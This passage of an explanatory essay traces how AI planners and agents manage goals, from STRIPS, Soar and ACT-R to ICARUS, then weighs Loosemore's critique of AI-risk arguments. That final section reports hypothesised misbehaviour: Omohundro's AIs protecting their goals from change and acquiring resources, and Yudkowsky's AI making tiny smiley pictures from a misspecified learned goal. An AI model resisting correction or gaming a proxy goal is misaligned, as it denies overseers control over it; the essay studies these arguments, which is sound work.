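2. The planner adds the moves "A onto B" and "B onto C" and links each to the goal it supplies. It doesn't yet decide which comes first.
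3. Moving A onto B makes Clear(B) false, but the robot needs Clear(B) to move B. This is a threat, so the planner adds the constraint that B moves before A.
4. Clear(A) is still open because C is on A. The planner adds the move "C onto the table".
5. Moving B onto C would make Clear(C) false, and the robot needs Clear(C) to move C. The planner adds the constraint that C moves before B.

The only order that satisfies both constraints is C, then B, then A. The planner never had to undo a move, because it didn't commit to an order until a constraint required one.

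In *Planning For Conjunctive Goals*, Chapman reduced earlier planners of this type to a simple algorithm called TWEAK and proved it correct and complete. TWEAK can also repair a conflict by adding a step. In the version of the problem with separate hand actions, Unstack(C, A) leaves the hand full and Pickup(B) needs it empty, so TWEAK inserts Putdown(C) between them.

Like Shakey's triangle tables, the links between steps and conditions record why each step is in the plan. Pollock (1998), in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, notes that this record helps an agent repair a plan that goes wrong. He also sees an advantage in leaving some steps unordered until the agent acts. A plan for baking bread may include turning on the oven and getting the flour, and which is better to do first depends on where the cook is standing.

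Pollock doubts that partial-order planning, as usually designed, would work for an agent in a complex environment. These planners rule out every threat to a plan before they propose it, which he argues an agent in the real world may be unable to do. He suggests that the agent should combine its separate plans provisionally and revise the result if it later finds a conflict.

### How hard is planning in general?

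A better control method doesn't make every planning problem easy. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for problems with a fixed, finite list of facts that can each be true or false. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem in polynomial time.

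The difficulty comes from the number of possible states. With n facts, there are up to 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Bylander's description of three blocks uses 12 facts, which allow 4,096 combinations, but only 13 are real arrangements. He proved that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by showing that STRIPS operators can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each step of the machine becomes three operators, each with at most two preconditions and two effects.

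As of February 2026, nobody had established exactly how hard planning is even for simpler operators, with only one precondition and one effect each. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) proved by computer that with six facts, and therefore 64 states, the shortest plan never needs more than 39 actions. They could not determine whether this maximum grows exponentially with the number of facts.

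Bylander's result means we shouldn't expect any planner to be fast on every STRIPS problem. He stresses that this is true of both linear and nonlinear planners, whether or not the program has an explicit description of its operators. The result therefore doesn't count against the goal stack in particular, or against writing goals as sentences.

It also describes only the worst case, and some kinds of problem can be much easier. In the blocks world, a program can always put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. This moves each block at most twice, and in the Sussman anomaly it happens to give the shortest plan. Finding the shortest plan for any arrangement of blocks is much harder. Bylander cites two proofs that it is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect a fast method for it either.

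### What the repairs left unchanged

All of these planners can start from the same two sentences, On(A, B) and On(B, C). According to Hauskrecht's slides, partial-order planners use STRIPS operators, and Chapman concluded that linear and nonlinear planners for joint goals all work the same way underneath. The four wasted actions in the ten-action plan come from the rule that the program may work only on the top goal. Without that rule, the same sentences lead to the six-action plan.

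Switching from a goal stack to a partial-order planner does not fix mistakes in the sentences it is given. The planner would still try to balance the blue block on the point of the red pyramid if its operators contained nothing about shape. Its links also still lead from every step to Finish, which holds the goals that the user wrote.

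## How did working agents use goal stacks, and why did some give them up?

Shakey's programs made a whole plan, carried it out, and made a new one if the facts no longer fitted. That works in a corridor where little changes. From the 1980s, researchers also built agents for surroundings that changed faster, such as simulated air combat. Many of these agents maintained a goal stack while they acted, which recorded both what the agent was doing and what it should do next.

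Some programmers and psychologists who used goal stacks later dropped them. The programmers found that a single stack works badly for two unrelated tasks. The psychologists, who had used stacks to model human thought, found that people lose track of their goals in ways that a stack can't reproduce.

### Intentions as stacks

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built at SRI in the 1980s, was an early belief-desire-intention agent. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are states it might try to bring about, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. The scheme draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions save people from reconsidering everything at every moment.

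PRS picks a plan that suits the situation from a library of ready-made plans written by programmers, whereas STRIPS worked out its plans from operators. In 1996, Anand Rao condensed the PRS approach into a small programming language called AgentSpeak(L). Each plan has a trigger (the event that calls for it), a context (what the agent must believe for the plan to apply) and a body (a list of steps). A step can be an action, a check on the agent's beliefs, or an achievement goal, which is a state that some other plan must bring about.

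Rao illustrates the language with a robot that clears litter from a multi-lane road. The table puts his three plans into words and adds a fourth, Recharge, to interrupt the robot.

| Plan | Trigger | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear litter | Litter appears in a lane | The robot is in that lane, and the bin is in lane y | Pick up the litter; achieve "robot in lane y"; drop the litter |
| Go | The goal "robot in lane y" | The robot is in another lane, and the next lane has no car in it | Move to the next lane; achieve "robot in lane y" |
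| Arrive | The goal "robot in lane y" | The robot is in lane y | Nothing |
| Recharge | The battery runs low | The charger is in lane z | Achieve "robot in lane z"; recharge |

In AgentSpeak(L), an intention is a stack of partly completed plans, and an agent can have several intentions at once. The program repeats this cycle:

1. Update the beliefs from the sensors, and record each change as an event.
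2. Pick one event and choose a plan that has this trigger and a true context.
3. If the event came from outside, start a new intention with the plan at the bottom. If the event is an achievement goal from an existing intention, push the plan onto that intention's stack.
4. Pick one intention and carry out the next step of its top plan. If the step is an achievement goal, record it as an event and let the intention wait for a plan. If the top plan has no steps left, pop it.

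Suppose that the charger is in lane 1, the robot and some litter are in lane 2, and the bin is in lane 4. The robot picks up the litter and moves to lane 3. Then its battery runs low, and the agent has two stacks:

| Intention | Stack, top item first |
|---|---|
| Litter | Go (still to do: be in lane 4) / Clear litter (still to do: drop the litter) |
| Battery | Recharge (still to do: be in lane 1, recharge) |

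Rao leaves the choice between intentions to a function that the programmer supplies. If that function selects the battery intention, the robot drives to lane 1 still holding the litter and recharges, which empties the second stack. The litter intention then continues where it stopped. Its next step is to be in lane 4, and the agent uses its current beliefs to choose a plan for getting there, so it doesn't matter that the robot has moved to lane 1.

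The timing of the interruption matters because the agent checks a plan's context only when it chooses the plan. Suppose the battery warning had come a moment later, after the agent chose Go for the move from lane 3 to lane 4 but before the robot moved. After recharging, the robot would be in lane 1, but the stack would still contain an instruction to move from lane 3 to lane 4.

Separate stacks also don't stop two tasks from undoing each other's work. If the function just gave each intention a turn, the robot could drive one lane towards the charger, then one lane back towards the bin, and repeat this until the battery was flat. The goals On(A, B) and On(B, C) conflicted in the same way within a single stack.

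AgentSpeak(L) also has a looser test of achievement than a goal-stack planner. The planner pops a goal when the facts make it true, whereas AgentSpeak(L) pops it when the plan for it runs out of steps. *Arrive* tests for the right lane only because Rao wrote it that way. Robert Kowalski's chapter *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More* acknowledges the same gap in its own design, where the agent checks whether each action succeeded but not whether the actions together achieved their goal. Some later languages in the belief-desire-intention family therefore have a kind of goal that the program keeps until it believes the goal is true.

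### Soar and its substates

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support any kind of intelligent behaviour once programmers add knowledge. Allen Newell, who co-wrote GPS, developed it with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s, and it is still in use. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Soar's working memory holds the agent's active goals, its perceptions and the intermediate results of its reasoning.

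Soar's knowledge consists mostly of if-then rules. Some rules propose operators, others express preferences among them, and a fixed procedure then selects one. An operator can be anything from a single turn of an aircraft to a whole mission. If the rules don't settle what to do, Soar reaches an impasse. The Soar manual lists three kinds: no rule proposes a new operator, the preferences don't decide between several available operators, or Soar has selected an operator but its rules don't specify how to carry it out.

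When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate whose goal is to resolve that impasse. Work in the substate can reach its own impasse, so the substates form a stack. Soar creates a subgoal when it lacks knowledge it needs, whereas GPS created one when it found a difference between the present state and the goal.

When Soar resolves an impasse, it removes the substate for that impasse and every newer substate. Soar's rules can respond to any level of the stack at any time, whereas a program with a strict goal stack has to clear the newer goals before it can detect that an older one has been satisfied. If the world happens to satisfy an old goal, Soar immediately drops that goal and all the work that served only it.

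A Soar program can work without a written goal. The manual's main example starts with three blocks on a table and ends with a tower of A on B on C. The program proposes the six possible moves, but nothing in the program favours any of them, so it picks one at random and repeats the process. A single rule detects the finished tower and halts the program. The goal exists only in that rule, so it determines when the program stops but doesn't affect which block moves next. A programmer could instead store a description of the tower in working memory and have a general rule compare the blocks with it. The manual recommends this where possible, but adds that some goals are hard to describe explicitly.

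### A pilot with more than one thing to do

TacAir-Soar was a Soar program that flew simulated military aircraft for training exercises. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) describe a 1997 exercise in which it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. Despite any problems with its single goal stack, the program was good enough for the military to rely on it.

When a TacAir-Soar pilot closes in on an enemy aircraft, its stack might contain these goals, oldest first:

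1. carry out the mission
2. intercept the enemy
3. attack with a missile
4. get into a firing position
5. gain sideways distance from the enemy's line of flight
6. turn to a new heading

Soar adds each goal because it cannot immediately complete the one before it. If the enemy's movements put the pilot in a firing position early, Soar removes goals 4, 5 and 6 together, and the pilot can fire.

The difficulty starts when the enemy makes a sudden turn. The pilot can't see a missile on its radar, so it has to work out from the turn whether the enemy has fired one, while still flying the plane. Interpreting the turn belongs on its own goal stack, because it isn't a step towards getting into a firing position, but Soar allows only one stack.

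TacAir-Soar's developers put the extra interpretation task on top of the existing stack, as if it were a subgoal of turning to a new heading. But Soar treats each goal on the stack as dependent on the goals below it. If any of the flying goals changed, Soar also deleted the interpretation task, even though it was unrelated to them. The developers reduced this risk by keeping such tasks short, usually a single decision.

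In *concurrent goals*, a guide for Soar programmers, Marinier describes how TacAir-Soar used the same trick to handle radio messages. He reports that many people disliked it because answering a message is not really a subgoal of flying to a waypoint. Treating it as one also interferes with learning. Soar can turn the result of a substate into a new rule, which saves it from solving the same problem again. But a rule learned while answering the radio may include irrelevant conditions about the flight, and then it may never apply again.

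Conflicting goals are harder to handle than unrelated ones. Jones, Tambe and colleagues (1993), in *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators*, discuss a pilot that has to destroy the enemy and survive. Neither goal is a subgoal of the other. The pilot should close in quickly to destroy the enemy, but stay out of range to survive. A good pilot gets close enough to fire, then turns sharply enough to keep the two aircraft apart but gently enough to keep the enemy on radar.

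A strict stack can't produce that turn, whichever goal is on top. With "destroy the enemy" on top, the pilot would fly straight in, and with "survive" on top, it would fly away, but the right angle depends on both goals at once. Separate stacks, as in AgentSpeak(L), would solve the radio message problem but not this one, because each stack would still produce its own manoeuvre.

TacAir-Soar's developers considered three changes in the mid-1990s. One, which Jones and others proposed in 1994, was to alter Soar so that it could hold several goal hierarchies at once. Another was to merge the operators of different hierarchies so that one stack could represent them all. The third was to clear the stack whenever a new task came up and rebuild it afterwards, using learned rules to reduce the computation needed for rebuilding.

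Marinier's guide shows how programmers went on to combine goals without changing Soar. They can write a joint goal, such as walking and chewing gum, with its own rules for mixing the two activities. But somebody has to write one for every combination, and ten goals already make 45 pairs, so most people avoid doing this.

A new task can also clear the stack. Marinier's example is an agent that has to count to 100 and answer messages. If a message arrives when the count is at 60, Soar deletes the counting substate, answers the message, and starts again from 0. With frequent messages, it never reaches 100. The agent can avoid this by storing the count in the top state, which is always present, so that a new counting substate can continue from it. But the stack then no longer keeps track of where the agent was, which was one of the reasons for having it.

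The most thorough solution is to take the goals off the stack. In a method called NGS, the top state contains a pool of goals, with links from each goal to its subgoals. Rules propose operators for every goal in the pool, and Soar typically picks among them at random, so work on one goal mixes with work on another, and an interruption deletes nothing. But programmers have to take special care when a series of steps must run without a break, or when two goals use the same data. NGS also doesn't work with the way Soar learns new rules, because that depends on substates.

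### What people remember of their goals

ACT-R, developed by John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, is a theory of human thought in the form of a program. It predicts how long each mental step takes, so researchers can compare its predictions with the times and errors of real people. In the 1990s, ACT-R kept its goals on a stack and never forgot them. However deep a goal was, the program recovered it immediately and intact after popping the goals above it.

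The usual test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes. Players move one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, moving the whole tower to another peg takes at least 15 moves. Suppose that all four are on peg A, numbered from 1 for the smallest to 4 for the largest, and that disk 4 has to go to peg C. Disk 3 is in the way and must go to B, so disk 2 must go to C, so disk 1 must go to B. Disk 1 is free to move. The stack, top item first, is:

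1 to B / 2 to C / 3 to B / 4 to C

After the first two moves, the goal of moving disk 3 is on top again, exactly when the player needs it.

People can work through nested subgoals. In a chapter on the Tower of Hanoi, Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere found that the times people took confirmed specific predictions of ACT-R about how they manage goals. They also noted that the puzzle itself has a nested structure, so people may go through nested subgoals because the puzzle requires it, regardless of how their memory works.

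In 2001, Anderson and Scott Douglass analysed how long people took over each move in 15-move problems. Forming and storing goals both affected these times, but retrieving them had the largest effect. A perfect stack retrieves goals without taking extra time. Anderson and Douglass concluded that goals fade like other memories, and their own model has no stack. It stores each goal as an ordinary memory with a pointer to its parent goal. The model can fail to retrieve a goal that has faded too far, but it can't retrieve the wrong one.

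Interruptions are a more direct test, because a stack should restore a suspended goal at full strength whatever happened in between. In two experiments reported in *Interrupting Problem Solving*, people who had to leave a puzzle for a short, unrelated task were slower to continue than people who worked without a break. The delay was longer if the other task was more demanding or came earlier in the solution. *Interruption of the tower of London task*, which used a similar puzzle, found that the delay also grew with the length of the interruption, and that the time needed to switch between tasks could not explain it.

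Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, built a model to explain such delays. They switched off ACT-R's goal stack and used only its ordinary memory. In their model, every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs behaviour. The activation m of a goal is

m = ln(n / √T)

where n is how many times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the time since the goal was formed. Rehearsal raises n quickly at first. When the person turns to something else, n almost stops growing while T continues to increase, so the goal fades.

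For example, take T in seconds and use Altmann and Trafton's assumption that a person can bring a goal to mind once every 100 milliseconds. Someone rehearses a goal for two seconds, then forms a second goal and rehearses that for two seconds, then gets on with the task:

| Time | Activation of goal 1 | Activation of goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | ln(20 / √2) = 2.65 | – |
| 4 s | ln(20 / √4) = 2.30 | ln(20 / √2) = 2.65 |
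| 12 s | ln(20 / √12) = 1.75 | ln(20 / √10) = 1.84 |

The newer goal becomes the most active at four seconds, as if it had been pushed onto a stack, but nothing pops it off. Both goals fade together, and the older one remains less active. Apart from random fluctuations, the older goal can become the most active again only with help from a cue, such as an object, that the person noticed while setting the goal aside and notices again now. A person's surroundings therefore partly replace the stack by helping the person return to the older goal.

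Longer rehearsal makes a goal harder to replace. If the person had rehearsed goal 1 for four seconds, its activation after two more seconds would be ln(40 / √6) = 2.79. A new goal rehearsed for those two seconds would reach only 2.65, so the old goal would still direct behaviour. Altmann and Trafton therefore expect people to spend some time rehearsing each new goal, but not too much. They also see a benefit in forgetting. Because the current goal always fades, people have to reconsider from time to time what they are doing, whereas a stack would keep them working on the same goal.

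Altmann and Trafton tested the model on existing data on people's times and errors in the Tower of Hanoi. Before their first move in the four-disk problem, people form the goal of moving disk 3. They need that goal again after their second move, five to ten seconds later, and think about other aspects of the puzzle in between. Altmann and Trafton point out that people would normally forget something under such conditions.

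Other evidence also suggests that people don't manage their goals as a stack. When a task doesn't force people to deal with the newest goal first, the order they choose varies greatly from person to person. People also forget some kinds of goal more than others, especially a last step that comes after the main goal, such as taking the original out of the photocopier. It is hard to adjust a stack model to make the same mistakes.

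According to Altmann and Trafton, the goal stack lasted so long in psychology because it started as a convenience. Early researchers wanted to know the order in which people take the steps of a problem, and a stack let them put off questions about memory. Psychologists later treated it as a finding about the mind. In 2000, for example, Mayr and Keele cited the popping of goals in ACT as support for the idea that the mind actively suppresses an intention once it has moved on to another task.

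The human experiments are evidence against the claim that an intelligent mind has to use a goal stack, since people are intelligent and get by with fading memories and reminders from their surroundings. The experiments are not a reason to keep stacks out of software, because a computer can store a thousand goals in order and lose none of them. TacAir-Soar's pilots are stronger evidence against stacks in software, because their memory was perfect and their single stack still caused trouble.

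### Where the bottom goal comes from

Something has to put the first goal on a stack. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems*, by the AI researcher Nick Hawes, divides motivation into needs, goal generation and goal selection. We can look for each in the agents above.

The litter robot's programmer wrote a plan triggered by litter, and each new piece of litter starts a new stack. The robot has no goal of keeping the road clean. People choose a TacAir-Soar pilot's mission in a briefing before take-off. They also set commit criteria, for instance that the pilot must intercept any enemy aircraft that approaches its airfield but leave others alone. When its radar shows an aircraft that meets the criteria, the pilot itself adopts the goal of intercepting it. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, the experimenter supplied the goal.

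The fox's goal of having cheese came from a maintenance goal, the standing rule about hunger. Kowalski's chapter gives another example, set on the London Underground, with the rule "if there is an emergency, then I get help". A passenger notices smoke and infers that there is a fire, and therefore an emergency, so the rule produces the goal of getting help. The passenger can get help by alerting the driver, which can be done by pressing the alarm button. Pressing the button completes the passenger's part, but the rule stays in force for the next emergency.

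An agent can satisfy such a rule in several ways. An if-then sentence is also true whenever its "if" part is false, so the fox could satisfy "if I become hungry, I have food and eat it" by making sure she never gets hungry. She could also make herself hungry and then eat. Kowalski's agents normally wait until the condition comes true for some other reason and then act on the conclusion, because anything else would be unnecessary work. That policy is part of the program that uses the rule, not the rule itself.

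ICARUS, a cognitive architecture by Pat Langley and Dongkyu Choi, shows the change from fixed goals to standing rules within a single system. It originally worked through a fixed list of top-level goals, as if, in Choi's words, "a godly entity" had handed them over. In 2010, Choi, in *Nomination and Prioritization of Goals in a Cognitive Architecture*, replaced the list with general goals, each with a condition and a priority. On every cycle, ICARUS compares the conditions with what it believes and creates a top-level goal for each match. When the condition is no longer true, the goal disappears. For driving in a city, the general goals include:

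| General goal | Condition | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay clear of a pedestrian | A pedestrian is ahead | 10 |
| Get clear of a car | A car is ahead | 5 |
| Obey a traffic signal (ambulance only) | A signal is ahead and there is no emergency | 2 |
| Cruise in lane | None | 1 |

In one run, the simulated driver has only the goal of cruising for the first ten cycles. On cycle 11, the driver comes up behind another car, and ICARUS adds the goal of getting clear of it. The driver steers into the next lane and speeds up at the same time, which serves both goals. ICARUS drops the extra goal once the driver has passed the car. If three pedestrians step into the road, ICARUS creates three goals, one for each. The older version needed one complicated goal for all pedestrians and could attend to only one of them at a time.

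A condition can also be partly true, in which case ICARUS lowers the priority in proportion. Choi's ambulance has an emergency level from 0 to 10. While it waits at a red light, the level rises to 8, so "there is no emergency" is only 0.2 true. The priority of obeying the signal falls to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, below the priority of 1 for cruising, and the ambulance drives through the red light. By the next junction, the level has fallen to 3, so the priority of obeying the signal is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and the ambulance obeys signals again.

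With these numbers, the ambulance ignores red lights whenever the level is above 5. That threshold follows from the priorities 2 and 1 rather than from an explicit rule. If signals had a priority of 4, the ambulance would wait at red lights until the level passed 7.5. Choi tested the design on only two driving scenarios and judged it by whether the behaviour looked right. His results therefore show that such goals can work together, but not how well a programmer could balance many of them.

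ICARUS thus generates particular goals and chooses among them, which covers two of the three parts in Hawes's survey. It has nothing that corresponds to a need, such as the fox's hunger, and the programmer writes its general goals and sets the priorities. Another architecture, Ron Sun's CLARION, does derive its goals from drives. Choi calls his rules a basic form of motivational structure and leaves open where the general goals should come from, though he expects the answer to involve motivation, emotion and obligation.

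## Is the goal stack really the default design for AI goals?

Between 2005 and 2015, Richard Loosemore argued that people who predict dangerous behaviour from advanced AI assume the machine has a goal stack, meaning that it stores its goals as written sentences and breaks them into subgoals. He thought their predictions would fail for other designs. His criticism fits some early writing on AI safety, but most kinds of working AI system have no goal stack, and the best-known argument he attacks doesn't depend on one.

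### How the claim developed

Loosemore first set out his view in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005), a post to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. He describes a mind with two parts, an intelligence and an underlying motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do. He said that as a cognitive scientist he had reasons to think AI would need this division, but in the post he assumed it without arguing for it.

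He wanted to separate having a motive from thinking about one. For example, he sometimes shouts at his son under stress, regrets it, and would switch off his anger for good if he could. He says this wish comes from self-knowledge and not from another motive. He was answering Brian Atkins, who had written that an AI built only to make paperclips would have no reason to override that goal, however well it understood itself. The example doesn't settle their disagreement, because a father who regrets shouting presumably cares about his son, and that could be the motive.

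In *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (October 2005), Michael Wilson quotes Loosemore as proposing a motivational and emotional system "distinct from the immediate goal stack". The two would be related, but people shouldn't confuse them. So Loosemore's own design apparently still had a goal stack in 2005. The stack would keep track of what to do next, and the motivational and emotional system would determine what the AI cared about.

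He later used this distinction to criticise *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argues that capable AIs with almost any goal will try to improve and protect themselves and acquire resources. On a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, Loosemore objected that Omohundro assumed a goal stack without saying so. His words survive in a reply signed "Mark", probably by Mark Waser, who published his own response to Omohundro in 2008. The exchange probably dates from around 2008 too, since Omohundro put the paper online in November 2007 and Loosemore mentions joining SL4 "a couple of years ago".

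Loosemore went through Omohundro's drives one at a time. He argued that in a goal stack, a drive to self-improve would have to be a sentence such as "Improve Thyself", which is too vague to determine what the machine does. Omohundro also expects AIs to protect their goals from change. Loosemore replied that a person can have no desire for something and still consider being rewired to enjoy it, but he thought a goal-stack machine almost certainly couldn't. He had little evidence that Omohundro was assuming a goal stack, though he said he believed Omohundro would agree that he was.

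Mark replied that the hidden assumption was optimising. A system that tries to get better at achieving its goals has a reason to improve itself, and he didn't think such a system needed a goal stack.

By 2011, Loosemore was describing the rival design as the whole field's tradition. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (2011), he defends a statement on his website that the mechanisms "traditionally" used to control AI systems are inherently unstable.

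### Canonical Logical AI

Loosemore gave the fullest version of the claim in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, his paper for a symposium at Stanford in March 2014. He calls the design that he thinks everyone assumes "Canonical Logical AI", or CLAI. It has:

- symbols that represent things in the world
- logical rules for combining the symbols into statements
- a degree of truth for each statement
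- methods for deriving new truths from old ones

Loosemore adds two conditions. The symbols can't have inner workings that make their combinations unpredictable, and each symbol must have a clear meaning of its own. A typical neural network breaks the second condition, because it may represent a dog by a pattern across thousands of units that mean nothing individually. A CLAI can still use a neural network for a supporting job such as vision, but not at its core.

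The last component is a "motivation and goal management system", which combines written goals and subgoals with an expected utility function. The AI acts to maximize its expected utility. Loosemore calls this system an extrapolation from a long line of goal planners that began with Newell and Simon's means-ends analysis.

Loosemore doesn't mention a stack in his definition. A partial-order planner also breaks written goals into subgoals, so it would fit this part of the definition as well as STRIPS does. When he writes "goal stack" elsewhere, he seems to mean any design with explicit goals and subgoals, whatever order the program works on them in.

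In 2015 Loosemore posted a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. In it he says the AI community widely assumes that CLAI is "the only meaningful class of AI worth discussing".

### The evidence for a default

The history of planning supports part of the claim that the goal stack is the default design. GPS, STRIPS, Soar and the 1990s versions of ACT-R, which together span four decades of research, all worked on the newest goal first. But GPS and STRIPS had no expected utility function. Loosemore's definition includes one, and that idea comes from economics, so the research tradition that began with means-ends analysis accounts for only half of the motivation system he describes.

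*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length proposal for safe AI, provides better evidence. It divides goals into supergoals, which the AI values for themselves, and subgoals, which it values only because they lead to a supergoal. The only top-level supergoal in this design is Friendliness, which roughly means behaviour that benefits people and doesn't harm them. Even self-improvement is a subgoal, which the AI wants only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good.

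Yudkowsky gives a numerical example of how a subgoal gets its value from the goal it serves. Suppose doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has a desirability of 8.94. The AI chooses A, which is better by 14.81. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E becomes a subgoal worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If A's advantage later falls to 10.06, E's value falls to 8.35. If A stops being worth doing, E loses all the value it got from A.

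This resembles a goal stack because one goal at the root gives every other goal its purpose. It also includes the numerical scoring that STRIPS lacked, so it is the closest match to the motivation system Loosemore defines.

Yudkowsky's design differs from a stack in three ways, however. First, its goals form a network, in which a subgoal can serve two parents at once or move from one to another. Second, he warns that a box in his diagram, such as "Goal B", need not be a single data structure and might be a complex of memories and experiences. Third, he regards subgoals as a shortcut. An AI with enough computing power could do without them and predict how well each possible action would serve the supergoal. A goal-stack planner without subgoals, by contrast, would have no way to find its first action.

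Yudkowsky mentions Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as a program that didn't divide the game into subgoals. It searched huge numbers of possible moves and scored the resulting positions by features such as the pieces left on the board.

### Designs without a stack

Planning research itself moved away from stacks. Partial-order planners dropped them in the 1970s, and two later methods also do without them.

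A heuristic-search planner starts from the present situation, tries possible actions, and estimates how far each result is from the goal. One common estimate ignores the delete lists, so nothing ever stops being true. In the earlier problem, a blue block B stands on the green block G, and the goal is to put the red pyramid R on G. Without delete lists, the hand still counts as empty after it picks up B, so the problem seems to need only three actions (Unstack(B, G), Pickup(R), Stack(R, G)), while the real plan needs four.

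The estimate is wrong, but it can still guide the planner to the four-action plan instead of the six-action detour. The estimate is three after the hand picks up either B or R. Putting B on the table then lowers it to two, whereas no next action after picking up R brings it below three.

A satisfiability planner turns the problem into one logical formula. It creates a true-or-false variable for each fact and action at each moment, such as "R is on G at time 4". The formula contains the initial facts, the rules for what actions need and change, and the goal. A general-purpose solver then looks for values that make the formula true. For the pyramid problem, no such values exist if the plan is limited to three actions, but they do exist if it can have four. The action variables that are true then give the steps of the plan. The solver can work on any part of the formula at any time, so the goal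 sentence is one condition among many.

Expert systems apply if-then rules that programmers write with the help of specialists. Some work forward from the facts to whatever conclusions follow, and these need no goal stack. Others work backward from a question, such as whether a patient has a certain infection. These effectively use a goal stack, because they look for rules that would answer the question, treat the conditions of those rules as new questions, and return to the original question afterwards.

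In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns which actions tend to bring more of them. Training pushes the program towards as much reward as possible, even though it may have no description of a goal.

The table compares these designs with those from earlier sections.

| Design | Written goals | Goal stack | Tries to maximise one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS and STRIPS | Yes | Yes | No |
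| AgentSpeak(L) | Yes | One for each intention | No |
| Soar | Optional | Yes, made of substates | Not required |
| Backward-working expert systems | A question to answer | In effect | No |
| Partial-order planners | Yes | No | No |
| Heuristic-search planners | Yes | No | No, though some look for the cheapest plan |
| Satisfiability planners | Yes | No | No |
| Forward-working expert systems | No | No | No |
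| Deep Blue | No | No | Yes, the score of a position |
| Reinforcement learning | Not required | No | Yes, total reward |
| Canonical Logical AI | Yes | Yes, or something similar | Yes |

Four of the ten working designs use a stack or something very close to one. The table lists kinds of design, so it doesn't show how many programs of each kind people have built. Only one design in it, the hypothetical CLAI, combines written goals, subgoals and a number to maximise.

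Even programs with written goals don't always have a single goal underlying the rest. DAYDREAMER, a program that imitates human daydreaming, creates top-level goals from needs. In a sample run in *DAYDREAMER goal-based agent*, the program is not in a romantic relationship and some needs that a relationship would meet are unsatisfied, so it adopts the goal of finding one. The goal's importance, 0.9, sets the strength of an emotion of interest attached to it. The needs and the emotion supply the motivation, as hunger did for the fox.

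Researchers also knew that an agent could have one top-level goal or many. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) discuss an agent that drops one of its motives. The agent has to find out which of its actions served that motive and reconsider any other goals that depended on it. Beaudoin and Sloman note that this is more complicated with several independent motives than with a single top-level goal, although interactions between the subgoals of one goal cause some of the same trouble.

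### Whose default is it?

Loosemore had argued that AI researchers wrongly built their systems from the high-level reasoning steps that people notice in their own minds. In an October 2005 reply, Wilson accused him of choosing "a small clique of researchers" with an outdated approach and generalising from them to the whole field. Wilson said Loosemore's point had been insightful around 1985 but had since become common knowledge. He said researchers had tried thousands of neural-network designs and hundreds of hybrid or statistical ones. He also listed programs whose behaviour comes from many small interacting parts, including John Holland's classifier systems.

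Loosemore insisted that this was not a straw man and that his opponents took the logic approach themselves. Wilson denied it the same day and mentioned that one of his own experimental programs solved problems with genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by varying and selecting them.

Wilson's evidence is mostly about how AI systems represent knowledge and reason, and much less about how they get their goals. On motivation, he thought Loosemore's plan to test different systems in simple virtual worlds was not unreasonable as research, though "ridiculously unsafe". His reply undermines the idea that the whole field used logic-based designs, but it doesn't show what researchers assumed about goals.

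Loosemore's own statements also conflict. In his 2015 essay, he blames "rigid adherence to the CLAI orthodoxy" for the failure to build AGI in almost sixty years. But he also describes "a yawning chasm" between real AI developers, who put sanity checks into their systems all the time, and writers such as Omohundro and Yudkowsky. In the discussion afterward, he said the AI builders he had talked to would never use a utility function and a goal stack in a real AI. He said most of them instead built planning engines with several goals and added other machinery to check the plans.

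The goal stack could hardly have held builders back for sixty years if they had always rejected it. The claim that it is the default design makes more sense as a claim about theory alone. On that reading, builders borrowed the planning methods but added more goals and checks, while people writing about risk imagined a machine with one goal and no checks. "Default" then describes what those writers assumed, so the claim can be true even though few working systems use a stack.

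The division between builders and theorists isn't clean, though. Loosemore named Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, among the builders who accepted his argument. Yet in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, from January 2012, Goertzel calls it "very useful" to separate an AI's goal strictly from its methods of achieving it, and says this idea guides his practical work. He accepts the separation that lets people discuss a machine's goal without discussing the rest of its design, but he isn't endorsing a goal stack.

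Not all the predictions that Loosemore criticises involve a written goal, either. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers train a neural network to recognise smiling faces and build an AI that pursues whatever the network recognises. The AI ends up making tiny pictures of smiley faces. Its goal is a pattern learned from photographs, not a sentence in a formal language. Yudkowsky defended the example in an email exchange with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, *Re: Two draft papers*, where he called the problem "general to supervised learning and reinforcement". Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky hadn't shown a general problem and was relying on primitive networks that fail trivially. They disagreed about how well a machine can learn, and neither argument depended on a goal stack.

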